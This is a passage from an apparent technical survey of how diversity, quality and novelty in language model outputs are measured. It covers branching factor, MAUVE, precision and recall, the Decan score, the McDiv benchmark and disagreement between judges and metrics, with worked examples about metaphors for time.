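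Reward models can also rank kinds of text differently from people. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches between a base model and its tuned version as it writes. On NoveltyBench prompts, a reward model scored the mixed system and the tuned model about equally, at 5.85 and 5.93. Four expert raters, using a five-point scale, gave the mixed system 4.04 and the tuned model 2.83. These scores don't show whether the reward model underrated the mixed system's answers or overrated the tuned model's. But developers often train tuned models to score well with reward models of this kind, so these reward models may score a tuned model's familiar style higher than equally good text in another style, which would understate the effective diversity of base models.

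A judge can also score outputs too highly to reveal differences in quality. Xu and Zhang had GPT-4o mini rate quality out of 100, and with English reasoning, all four of their models scored between 95 and 98. Ratings this close to the top might not show whether a technique for adding variety made answers slightly duller.

Format also affects quality scores. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, found that the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 translated and summarised worse than its base model, which they attribute to using plain text without a chat template. A diversity score that discounted these outputs for quality would have penalised the tuned model for the researchers' choice of format.

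When a language model judges both quality and similarity, its biases can enter the score twice. A judge that overlooks differences between polished stories, for example, would give tuned models high marks for quality and low marks for variety. Using one model to rate quality and another to sort ideas reduces this risk if the two don't share preferences.

The judge's accuracy matters more when a model is trained to do well on a diversity score. Li and colleagues used the extended version of NoveltyBench's classifier in a reward that multiplied an answer's quality by its difference from the other answers. Reinforcement learning on quality alone cut the count for Llama 3.1 8B from 5.28 to 2.08. With the combined reward, the count was 5.49, and quality scores on separate benchmarks also improved.

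In one of their examples, a user shopping for a leather wallet asked for one website and no explanation. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, the wallet company Bellroy, with several sentences of reasons each time. The researchers consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ. But the user had asked not to see the reasons, so for them the four answers contained three ideas.

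### Quality–diversity curves

Reporting quality and variety separately lets readers decide how to weigh them, whereas a single utility score fixes the weighting in advance. Wang and colleagues reported them separately for Llama-3-8B and its tuned version, using ten answers to each of a set of WildChat prompts and the NoveltyBench classifier.

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
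| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the tuned model scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The quality ratio has little meaning if the scale starts at 1, as it does in NoveltyBench. Renumbering the scale to start at 0 would give the tuned model 6.62 and the base model 0.28, a ratio of 24, for the same answers.

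The averages do show that the base model gave few good answers. Its average was 1.28 on a scale that starts at 1, so at most 4% of its answers could have reached the tuned model's average of 7.62. Most of its 8.13 distinct answers were therefore close to set R in quality. A prompt better suited to a base model might have improved them.

Two points also describe only two settings, whereas a quality–diversity curve covers a range. If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is better however a user weighs quality against diversity. When Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, models trained for both quality and diversity had a higher curve throughout than those trained for quality alone, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

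Curves often cross, so researchers summarise them with numbers. Wang and colleagues use coverage, the area under a method's curve, and dominance, the method's share of the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of results that no other result beats on both quality and diversity. They averaged both measures over 22 combinations of 11 diversity metrics and 2 quality metrics. For metrics of meaning, coverage was almost equal for the base models (0.098) and the tuned ones (0.104), while the mixed system reached 0.360. The tuned models were well ahead on metrics of wording, but the researchers attribute their high dominance there to long, poor-quality text generated at high temperatures.

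An area depends on where the axes start. One model might have a diversity of 3 and a quality of 8, and another a diversity of 8 and a quality of 3. If both axes start at zero, each model's area is 24. If the quality axis starts at 2 because anything lower is useless, the areas are 18 and 8. Sumita and colleagues start each axis at the lower of their base and tuned models' scores at a temperature of 1. This is reasonable within one study, but the resulting areas can't be compared with those from studies of other models.

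Their curves also show that increasing diversity reduces quality more at some temperatures than at others. They sampled Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 at temperatures from 0 to 2 on translation and summarisation. Diversity generally rose with temperature, while quality stayed fairly steady up to a temperature of 1 and then fell sharply. A comparison of only two temperatures would have suggested almost no loss of quality if they were 0.5 and 1, but a large loss if they were 1 and 1.5.

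## Measuring the probability distribution itself

A quality–diversity curve, like every score so far, uses a sample of finished answers. On some prompts, researchers can measure the model's probability distribution more directly by listing every possible answer or reading the probability of each token.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

A roll of a 20-sided die has only 20 possible results, so we can write down a model's whole distribution over them. Its entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, the same formula as for groups of ideas, but p is now the probability of each answer. A fair die gives every number a probability of 0.05, so its entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If a model answers 17 half the time, and 13 and 14 a quarter of the time each, its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The effective number of answers is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is 20 for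 the die and 2.8 for the model.

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can run it once on the prompt and read the probability of every number. This works only if the number comes first in the reply. A model may begin "You rolled a" or "The result is", which splits the probability of 17 between several phrasings. A model that reasons first usually picks a number while reasoning, so the probability of that number in the answer is close to 1 even if another run would produce a different one.

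Companies that offer their models only as a service usually reveal few token probabilities or none, so researchers have to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. With 1,000 rolls, the margin of error for a number that comes up 5% of the time is about 1.4 percentage points. A small sample also limits the measured entropy, as it does for semantic entropy. Ten rolls of a fair die cannot show more than 3.32 bits.

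### The branching factor

Nobody can list every possible story, but the choices for the next token always form a finite list, and that list has an entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, combine the entropies of all the steps into one number, the branching factor:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole text, using natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens. H equals the sum of the average entropies at each step. A branching factor of 3 means the text is as unpredictable as if each token were drawn from three equally likely options.

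The average branching factor does not show where the choices occur. Suppose a model writes two tokens, with two equally likely options for each. It can produce four texts, and its branching factor is 2. Another model chooses among four equally likely first tokens, each of which determines the second. It can also produce four texts and has the same branching factor.

Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor in four steps:

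1. Sample 50 answers to a prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.
2. For a short answer, calculate the entropy at every step and take the average. For a long one, average −ln p over the tokens the model chose.
3. Average the results over the 50 answers and take the exponential.
4. Average over the prompts.

The shortcut for long answers works because the expected value of −ln p at each step is that step's entropy, so the differences between the two tend to cancel out over many tokens. Yang and colleagues recommend switching to it between 20 and 50 tokens. Their estimates are still too low because small samples miss rare paths. For one tuned Llama model, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew from 4 answers to 64. The top-p setting also lowers the estimates. If one token has a probability of at least 90%, top-p removes all the others, and that step counts as having zero entropy.

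The researchers found that base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had branching factors two to five times as high as those of the tuned versions on exam questions, news, stories and other tasks. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. In another family of models, the branching factor on story prompts was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after DPO.

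Small differences in branching factor compound over a text. If the base model's branching factor stayed at 4.05 and the SFT model's at 2.35 for ten tokens, the base model would have about 230 times as many effective continuations.

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued, so the decline comes at least partly from the model conditioning on its own text. An average over long answers will therefore tend to be lower than an average over short ones, so a fair comparison uses the same token positions in both.

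Temperature also matters. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3-70B base model and 1.28 for its tuned version. These settings had already removed most alternatives from both models. Raising the temperature to 1 and switching top-p off lowered the base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the tuned model's only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The tuned model had fewer alternatives to restore, which helps explain why temperature has less effect on tuned models.

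The main weakness of the branching factor as a measure of the diversity of ideas is that it counts tokens. A model that is equally likely to write "Time is a river" and "Time is a stream" has two effective choices for the last word, though both sentences express the same idea. If it instead writes "river" 99% of the time and "loom" 1% of the time, the sentences express different ideas, but the number of effective choices is only 1.06. Yang and colleagues describe the same limitation. They also found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and distinct-n, so the branching factor is also a poor guide to variety of wording in a small sample.

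The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens tends to give a lower branching factor for the same range of texts, so raw figures from different model families are not comparable. Ratios between a base model and its own tuned version avoid this problem because both use the same tokenizer.

### Matching human text

A distribution can have the right entropy but assign the wrong probabilities. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.88 bits. A model that simulates it with tails 70% of the time has the same entropy. A model that gives heads and tails equally often has a higher entropy and is also wrong. To detect these errors, we have to compare the model's distribution with a reference distribution.

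For open-ended writing, the usual reference is a large collection of human text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, distinguish two ways in which a model can depart from it. The model may write text that people would not write, or it may fail to write text that people would. Their score, also called MAUVE, combines both errors:

1. Collect several thousand human texts and several thousand from the model, and turn them all into embeddings.
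2. Sort the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, and find the share of human texts (P) and of model texts (Q) in each.
3. Blend the two distributions in some proportion, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the blend and of Q from the blend.
4. Repeat for every proportion, plot the two divergences as a curve after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, and take the area under it.

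The blend is necessary because the divergence between P and Q is infinite whenever one of them gives zero probability to something the other produces. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

Pillutla and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2's continuations of web pages. Always taking the most likely token produced repetitive text and scored 0.02, while plain sampling scored 0.88 and top-p sampling scored 0.94. They also built deliberately bad text by choosing the first 15% of tokens at random and the rest so that the whole text was as predictable on average as human writing. This text scored 0.06, although a measure of average predictability could not have distinguished it from human writing.

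MAUVE cannot show whether a model's output lacks variety or strays off topic. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) demonstrated this with news articles. The reference set contained world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, so it lacked variety. Another added business and technology to the two reference topics, so half of it was off topic. MAUVE gave the two test sets almost identical scores.

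They therefore report two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the range of human texts, so it is low when the model writes things people do not. Recall is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's texts, so it is low when the model misses part of what people write.

To estimate the ranges, Le Bronnec and colleagues embed 4,000 human texts and 4,000 model texts. They draw a sphere around each human text, extending to its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Together, these spheres form the human range. They construct the model's range the same way.

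An invented example shows how these measures differ from entropy. Suppose that when people are asked for a metaphor about time, 40% choose a river, 30% a thief, 20% a debt and 10% a loom. If we knew every probability exactly, five models would score as follows.

| Model's answers | Effective number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentages as people | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Always a river | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 |
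| River 97%, the other three 1% each | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four equally often | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four nonsense answers equally often | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models are equally spread out, but only one covers anything that people would write. The third has perfect recall even though a user would almost always get a river, because recall, like the coverage of sentence structures, ignores frequency. Recall therefore needs to be reported with an effective number. In real samples, a few stray texts can also inflate the range, since a text with no close neighbours gets a large sphere.

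A writer looking for ideas might prefer the fourth model, which offers more variety than people do, but MAUVE would score it below the first because it matches human writing less closely. MAUVE is better suited to evaluating models meant to simulate human writing, and recall to checking whether a model has lost part of the human range.

Le Bronnec and colleagues had base and tuned models continue web pages from their first ten words. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. MAUVE showed no clear difference between the two groups, probably because the gain in precision offset the loss in recall. Larger models had higher recall. In a separate test on writing biographies, tuned models covered more of the human range when the prompt contained more examples, up to a point.

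The Llama 2 base and tuned models used the same temperature, 0.6, but the Pythia models used 1.0, so differences between families partly reflect the settings. Recall scores also depend on the embedder. On the biographies, scores based on GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on the closely related GPT-2 XL, but only 0.67 with those based on RoBERTa-large.

The web-page test also measured variety across prompts, not within a response set. Precision and recall stabilized only at about 3,000 texts, and few studies could collect that many human answers to one prompt.

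Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to recover lost coverage. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, found that it often fails to raise recall, and that temperature works well in both directions only if the model was trained for coverage. For example, suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 90% of the time, the missing metaphor "loom" 0.1%, and each of 9,900 nonsensical tokens 0.001%. A temperature of 2 makes the distribution far more spread out, but nonsense rises from about 10% of answers to 97%, while "loom" stays at about 0.1%.

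### Decan

A measure called Decan uses token probabilities without needing human text for comparison. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, start from the fact that language models pick up patterns in their input. If the answers in a set are alike, a model that has most of them in its input should find the remaining one easy to predict. The calculation has five steps:

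1. Choose a base model to do the scoring, and give it the prompt and all but one of the n answers.
2. Find the probability it assigns to the remaining answer. The surprise is −log₂ of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes (about one per letter in English).
3. Repeat with the answers in many random orders and take the average, aₙ.
4. Find the surprise of each answer given only the prompt, and average these to get h. The coherence is C = 2⁻ʰ.
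5. Multiply: Decan = C × aₙ.

The coherence term is meant to penalise nonsense, which stays surprising however many examples the scoring model is given. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on artificial sets of ten answers, with Qwen2.5-3B and the older, much smaller GPT-2 as scoring models.

| Set | C, Qwen | aₙ, Qwen | Decan, Qwen | Decan, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
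| One coherent answer, reworded | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Several kinds of coherent answer | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Several kinds of scrambled answer | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coherent and incoherent answers mixed | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Both scoring models rank random characters last and rank several kinds of coherent answer above a single kind. But Qwen2.5-3B ranks scrambled answers above coherent ones, and both models score the mixture of coherent and incoherent text highest.

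The formula explains much of this. If the answers have nothing in common, seeing the others doesn't help the scoring model predict each one, so aₙ equals h and the score is h × 2⁻ʰ. The score rises with h, peaks at 0.53 when h is 1.44 bits per byte, and then falls. With Qwen2.5-3B, the coherent answers had an average surprise of about 0.8 bits per byte, and the scrambled ones 2.36. At either level, unrelated answers would score about 0.46. The coherence term therefore suppresses random characters but does little to penalise moderately garbled text.

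In another test, Khoriaty and colleagues built sets of 20 short pieces about rain in between one and ten formats, such as a haiku, a recipe and a legal disclaimer. The total surprise of the last piece rose steadily from 9.3 bits with one format to 77.8 bits with ten. This shows that Decan's main component responds to variety, but formats differ far more obviously than metaphors or plots do.

The researchers then applied Decan to the four published stages of OLMo-2-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and scored them with Qwen2.5-3B. One set of prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and the other from NoveltyBench.

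| Stage | AlpacaEval, 150 prompts | NoveltyBench, 39 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Most of the drop came with SFT, and RLVR changed little. The branching factor of the other model family also fell most at SFT.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the base model received plain prompts and the tuned models received chat templates. Off-task text may also account for some of the base model's lead, since its score of 0.481 is not far below the 0.53 that unrelated answers can reach.

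Length affects the results too, because later parts of a long answer are easier to predict. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the answers to each prompt to the length of the shortest, and dropped prompts whose shortest answer was under 50 bytes. This removed 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts, including many that call for a short answer, such as a name. The order of the stages was the same when they scored the uncut answers to every prompt.

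Decan needs probabilities only from the scoring model, so it can compare closed models from their text alone. It cannot distinguish shared ideas from shared wording or format, since any of these can make the next answer easier to predict. On sets of answers that people had labelled as more or less diverse, it was less accurate than a good embedding score.

The choice of scoring model can change the direction of a result as well as its size. An example in one format made an answer in a different format easier for Qwen2.5-3B to predict, by 1.9 bits on average, but harder for GPT-2, by 3.7 bits. The number of answers also matters, because a scoring model with enough examples can learn to predict even a varied set. Decan scores are therefore comparable only when the scoring model and the number of answers are the same.

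## Testing whether a metric captures useful variety

All the metrics described so far return a number for any response set, even nonsense. To learn what that number reflects, researchers need to test the metric on sets whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant proposed a framework for this, which later studies have reused. A person or a model writes response sets at different levels of one kind of diversity, and the metric scores each set. The Spearman correlation between the levels and the scores, which depends only on their order, then shows how well the metric tracks that kind of diversity.

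### Temperature and ideas as test cases

In the decoding test, a language model generates sets of responses, and the sampling temperature controls how diverse they are. Tevet and Berant used three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening from a film script. They used models from 2019 and sampled sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2.

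In the content test, each crowd worker wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content and structure as different as they could. The worker then picked one response and reworded it five times. The wording varies in both sets, but the first contains several ideas and the second only one. The researchers collected 100 sets of each kind for every task. In both tests, ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

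| Test | Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Story endings | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Decoding | Replies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Decoding | Film openings | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content | Story endings | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content | Replies | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content | Film openings | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked sampling temperature better than people did, but it was much worse than people at distinguishing sets of outputs that expressed many ideas from sets that expressed only one. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, came closer to the human ratings in this test of content.

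The researchers concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. In one of their example stories, a man sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, most endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The new words in the second ending raise the distinct-n score, although the ending adds no usable idea.

A metric can therefore do very well on the decoding test and poorly on the content test. Khoriaty and colleagues found an extreme case in one component of Decan, their measure of how surprising an answer remains after a model has seen the others. Without the coherence term, this component correlated 0.93 with temperature on the film openings, but only 0.44 with the number of ideas. They treat the correlation with temperature as a sanity check, since raising the temperature directly makes answers less predictable,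 which is what the component measures.

The content test's correlations look lower partly because its labels have only two values. If no two sets had the same score, even a metric that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. The human ratings of story endings, at 0.85, were therefore close to this maximum.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. For each metric, Tevet and Berant found the cutoff that best separated the two kinds of set. Distinct-n classified 67% to 77% of sets correctly, depending on the task, compared with 79% to 90% for Sentence-BERT and 81% to 95% for the human ratings. Guessing would classify 50% correctly. The other figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same sets they then classified.

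Distinct-n did better than guessing because changing an idea almost always means changing some of the words. A metric of wording can therefore detect some of the variety in content without measuring it directly.

### McDiv and a flaw in its construction

Tevet and Berant used the content test's method to build a larger benchmark, McDiv, with about 6,000 response sets. They also released a harder subset of about 3,000. To make it, they sorted the sets by distinct-n score, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of many-idea and one-idea sets from each group. Both kinds therefore have similar distinct-n scores, so a metric cannot succeed by measuring the same differences in wording as distinct-n.

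Distinct-n has a correlation of zero on this subset by design, so that result is not further evidence against it. On story endings, the correlation for Sentence-BERT fell from 0.75 on the full benchmark to 0.63 on the subset. The correlation for BERT-STS, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are, fell from 0.57 to 0.34. Much of BERT-STS's apparent success had therefore depended on wording. People did better than both metrics. On 200 sets from the subset for each task, human ratings had correlations of 0.70 to 0.84, about 0.1 higher than Sentence-BERT on the same sets.

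Khoriaty and colleagues found a flaw in how workers made the one-idea sets. Workers chose which of their five responses to reword, and in the story task they tended to pick specific or dramatic endings. One many-idea set included "Joel fired the cook when things went too far downhill." One of the one-idea sets reworded the end of a basketball game, beginning with "He scored winner." The one-idea endings were less predictable to a language model given no other answers from the set, at 1.15 bits per byte compared with 0.98 for the many-idea endings. The gap remained among endings of similar length, except the longest.

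A metric can therefore succeed without measuring diversity. Decan's coherence term scores each answer separately, so it can't measure how the answers differ. Yet on the harder story subset, this term alone classified 64% of sets correctly, compared with 63% for the full Decan score, so the full score's success there may owe little to diversity. A useful control for any benchmark would be to score the answers one at a time and check whether those scores alone predict the labels.

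Decan's best result was 84.6% accuracy on the film openings in the full benchmark, where Sentence-BERT reached 89.7%. It also trailed Sentence-BERT on the other two tasks and on the harder subset. The 84.6% may be optimistic, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose Decan's formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark. Replacing the scoring model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered performance on 11 of 12 classification tests.

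McDiv has limits even without the flaw. Its texts are usually a sentence long, and each set contains five responses that express either one idea or several. A metric that separates these extremes may not distinguish three ideas from four, or detect that 15 of 16 stories share a plot.

### Whether metrics agree with one another

Without labelled sets, researchers can at least check whether different metrics lead to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues did this with 5,809 sets of ten responses. Three small tuned models answered four groups of prompts using five generation methods, which made 60 conditions. They compared three metrics: embedding distance, a score for how much of each response lies outside any 5-to-12-word phrase that also appears in another response, and diversity ratings from the language model Gemini 3 Flash.

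They also measured novelty, defined as difference from the answers the same model gives with ordinary sampling. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Metrics compared | Diversity, single sets | Diversity, condition averages | Novelty, condition averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Judge and phrases | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings and phrases | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

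Chen and colleagues conclude that comparisons between methods hold whichever metric is used, which is too strong for diversity. When they ranked the five ways of generating answers under each metric, Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.60 to 0.65. If there are no ties, two metrics put 18% to 20% of the pairs of methods in opposite orders.

The high agreement on novelty is partly a result of the test's design. Ordinary sampling is one of the five methods, and its answers are also the reference, so it scores near the minimum on every metric. Leaving out ordinary sampling lowered the correlation between the judge and embeddings on single responses from 0.79 to 0.70.

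Random error does not explain the disagreements. When the researchers split the prompts into two halves, each metric's condition averages correlated at 0.97 or higher between the halves, so the metrics were consistently measuring different things. This stability is not evidence that a metric is valid, since average word length would probably pass the same test.

The phrase-based score was also near its maximum for sets that the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising with the judge's rating up to 5. A metric that levels off this early could detect severe repetition but miss the difference between moderate and high variety.

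Metrics can disagree about whether diversity has risen or fallen. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) introduced a score for how much two stories differ in structure. A language model represents each story as a graph of characters, places and events, replacing their names with labels such as "Character1". The score is the estimated number of additions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph. If one story is about a girl searching for a lost dog and another is about a boy searching for a lost kite, and the events match, the score should be close to zero.

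The researchers applied several metrics to the tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to a version trained further on stories written jointly by a base model and a tuned one. Average embedding distance rose from 0.25 to 0.39 after the extra training, but structural distance fell from 0.47 to 0.38. The further-trained model's stories may have covered more subjects with fewer kinds of plot. They were also less coherent (3.7 out of 5, down from 4.5), which could have raised the embedding distance without adding ideas. Sahu and colleagues report that their score matches judgments of structural diversity better than metrics of meaning do, so it is a reasonable choice for comparing plots. The score relies on a language model's estimate, but a slower method that builds the graphs and calculates the edits gave comparable results.

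### How far people agree

The human ratings in the content test are averages of ten, and an average can be reliable even when individuals often disagree. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of only 0.4, the average of ten raters has a reliability of

(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

The accuracy of the average therefore doesn't show how accurate a single reader would be. In Jain and colleagues' study of task types, raters agreed about creative writing 74% of the time, but chance alone would produce 50% agreement if "same" and "different" were equally common verdicts.

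People also find it hard to judge one kind of diversity at a time. When Tevet and Berant asked workers to rate only the variety of content, their ratings were about the same as general ratings. When they asked only about form, the ratings still correlated with the number of ideas, at 0.35 to 0.56. The raters may have let content influence their judgments, or the reworded sets may have been less varied in form. A question about "diversity" should therefore include examples of what counts.

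The wording of the question is only one of several choices that affect the ratings. In a pilot with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. They made three changes for the main study:

1. Workers wrote their own response first, which ensured that they had read the prompt.
2. They rated the quality of one response, and were then told to ignore quality when rating diversity.
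3. They saw no more than ten responses at a time, because larger sets were hard to judge.

Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair. For replies, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for pairwise ratings, and an experiment cost $360 instead of $1,120. The comparison is not exact because the pairwise ratings used sets of five rather than ten. Results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

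Language models are a cheaper source of ratings, but they agree less about diversity than about quality or novelty. Chen and colleagues gave five models the same instructions and 95 sets of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.39 for diversity, 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty. All five models agreed on the diversity score for only 5% of the sets. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the comparison of metrics above, rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than each of the other four, all OpenAI models.

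These sets came from one small model using one method for increasing variety. A narrow range of diversity tends to lower alpha, so judges might agree more on sets that differ more in diversity. Judges might also agree and still be wrong. The 2025 comparison of metrics for commonsense generation by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala has this weakness. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that its ratings came from GPT-4o instead of people. A metric that matches those ratings may only reflect GPT-4o's idea of diversity.

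### Testing a metric before using it

A researcher can find many faults in an afternoon by editing response sets and checking how the score changes. The edits should use prompts and answers like those in the planned study:

1. **Repeat an idea in new words.** Replace one answer with a paraphrase of another. A metric of content should fall.
2. **Add a new idea.** Replace a repeated answer with one that expresses a different idea in similar words. The score should rise.
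3. **Add noise.** Replace a good answer with scrambled text. A quality-adjusted score should fall. If an unadjusted score rises, it needs a separate measure of quality.
4. **Change the length.** Lengthen or shorten every answer without changing its idea. The score should stay about the same.
5. **Plant a known number of ideas.** Build sets of equal size with one idea, two ideas and so on, varying the wording within each idea. The score should rise at every step.
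6. **Change the embedder or judge.** Score the same sets with at least one alternative. The ranking of the models under comparison should not change.

Set Q, which compares time to a thief, a river, a debt and a loom, shows how this works for distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The first three edits replace "Time is a loom" with new text.

| Edit to set Q | Usable ideas | Distinct-1 | Correct direction? |
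|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.44 | |
| "Time is a thief" again | 3 | 0.38 | Yes |
| "Time robs us all" | 3 | 0.56 | No |
| "spoon glacier hum under" | 3 | 0.63 | No |
| "to all of us" added to every answer | 4 | 0.34 | No, it should not change |

Distinct-1 passes the exact-repeat test but fails the others. It would pass the fifth test if every planted answer had the form "Time is a …", because each new idea would then add exactly one new word. The planted answers therefore need varied wording.

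The fifth test also shows how to interpret the size of a difference. Suppose a perfect judge gives two answers a distance of 0 if they share an idea and 1 if they don't. For 20 answers divided equally among the ideas, the average distance is 0.53 with two ideas, 0.84 with five and 0.95 with ten. Doubling the number of ideas from five to ten adds only 0.11. Average distance ranks the sets correctly, but a small difference near the top of the scale can represent many ideas.

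Some metrics have settings that depend on the data, and these need testing too. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, scored texts that people wrote with and without AI help. Their measure, CDiv, is the average over pairs of

1 − exp(−d²/σ²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is the median distance for that type of task. A pair at the median distance always scores 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. If every distance doubled, σ would double as well and no score would change. CDiv can therefore compare groups doing the same type of task, which is how Nguyen and colleagues use it, but it cannot show whether stories vary more than scientific hypotheses.

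One edited set is weak evidence, because an embedder may handle one paraphrase well and another badly. It is better to make each edit for several dozen prompts and report the share of prompts on which the score moved in the right direction. A metric that passes on 95% of prompts is much more reliable than one that passes on 60%, even if the average change is the same.

### Results on sets P, Q and R

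The three sets about time provide a quick version of the same check. P rewords one idea and R is nonsense, so a metric of useful variety should rank Q above both.

| Family of metrics | Q above P? | Q above R? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases: distinct-n, self-BLEU up to three words | No | No | Calculated |
| Embeddings: average distance, Vendi score | Probably | Probably not | Expected; nonsense raised embedding distance in earlier tests |
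| Contradiction and entailment | Probably | Probably tied | Expected |
| Number of distinct ideas | Yes | Tied | Assumes that the judge groups answers correctly and treats R as four ideas |
| Distinct ideas weighted by quality | Yes | Yes | Calculated from assumed quality scores |
| Entropy and branching factor | Unclear | Probably not | Expected; requires the probabilities of the models that wrote the sets |
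| Decan | Unclear | Unclear | The answers are too short for a dependable score |

Only the quality-weighted count clearly passes, assuming perfect grouping and plausible quality scores. With a poor judge, it could fail too. The embedding result is also uncertain, because the answers in Q share a frame that makes them more alike than their ideas are.

### Different ideas that nobody wants

In all these tests, a new idea counts as a gain if it is coherent and answers the prompt. A fourth set could contain "Time is a stapler", "Time is a car park", "Time is a lampshade" and "Time is a spoon". These are four different ideas in grammatical sentences, so the set would get the same count as Q. A poet might use one of them, but most people who asked for a metaphor would prefer Q.

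A quality score can correct for this only if it measures usefulness as well as fluency. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether each text was usable and whether its creativity was low, medium or high, then multiplied the two ratings. An unusable text scores zero however original it is. But people rated each text separately, so four copies of an excellent metaphor would all score well unless the ratings were combined with a count of distinct ideas.

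Even a good combination leaves out what the user intends to do with the answers. Someone choosing a title needs one excellent option and gains almost nothing from three weak alternatives, while someone planning a series of poems may need all four ideas. The studies above asked people to judge finished texts, not to work with the sets. A more direct test would give writers response sets with different scores on a metric, then compare how soon they find something they want to use and how good their finished work is.

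## Measuring novelty against earlier text

A model asked ten times for the opening line of a novel could return the openings of ten famous books. That set would score high on a diversity metric, although the model had written nothing new. A single answer can also be new, even though it has no diversity to measure. To tell whether an answer is new, researchers need to compare it with a reference corpus, a stated body of earlier text.

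The comparison corpus determines what a novelty score means. Searching the model's own training data can show whether the model might have copied a phrase, while searching the web can show whether someone had already published it. Comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt shows how unusual it is for that prompt. Despite its name, NoveltyBench counts the different ideas within one response set and makes none of these comparisons.

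### Counting unseen phrases

The simplest score is n-gram novelty, the share of an output's n-grams that never occur in the corpus. "Time is a tailor who never measures twice" has eight words, so it has five 4-grams. If the corpus contains "who never measures twice" but none of the other four, its 4-gram novelty is 80%.

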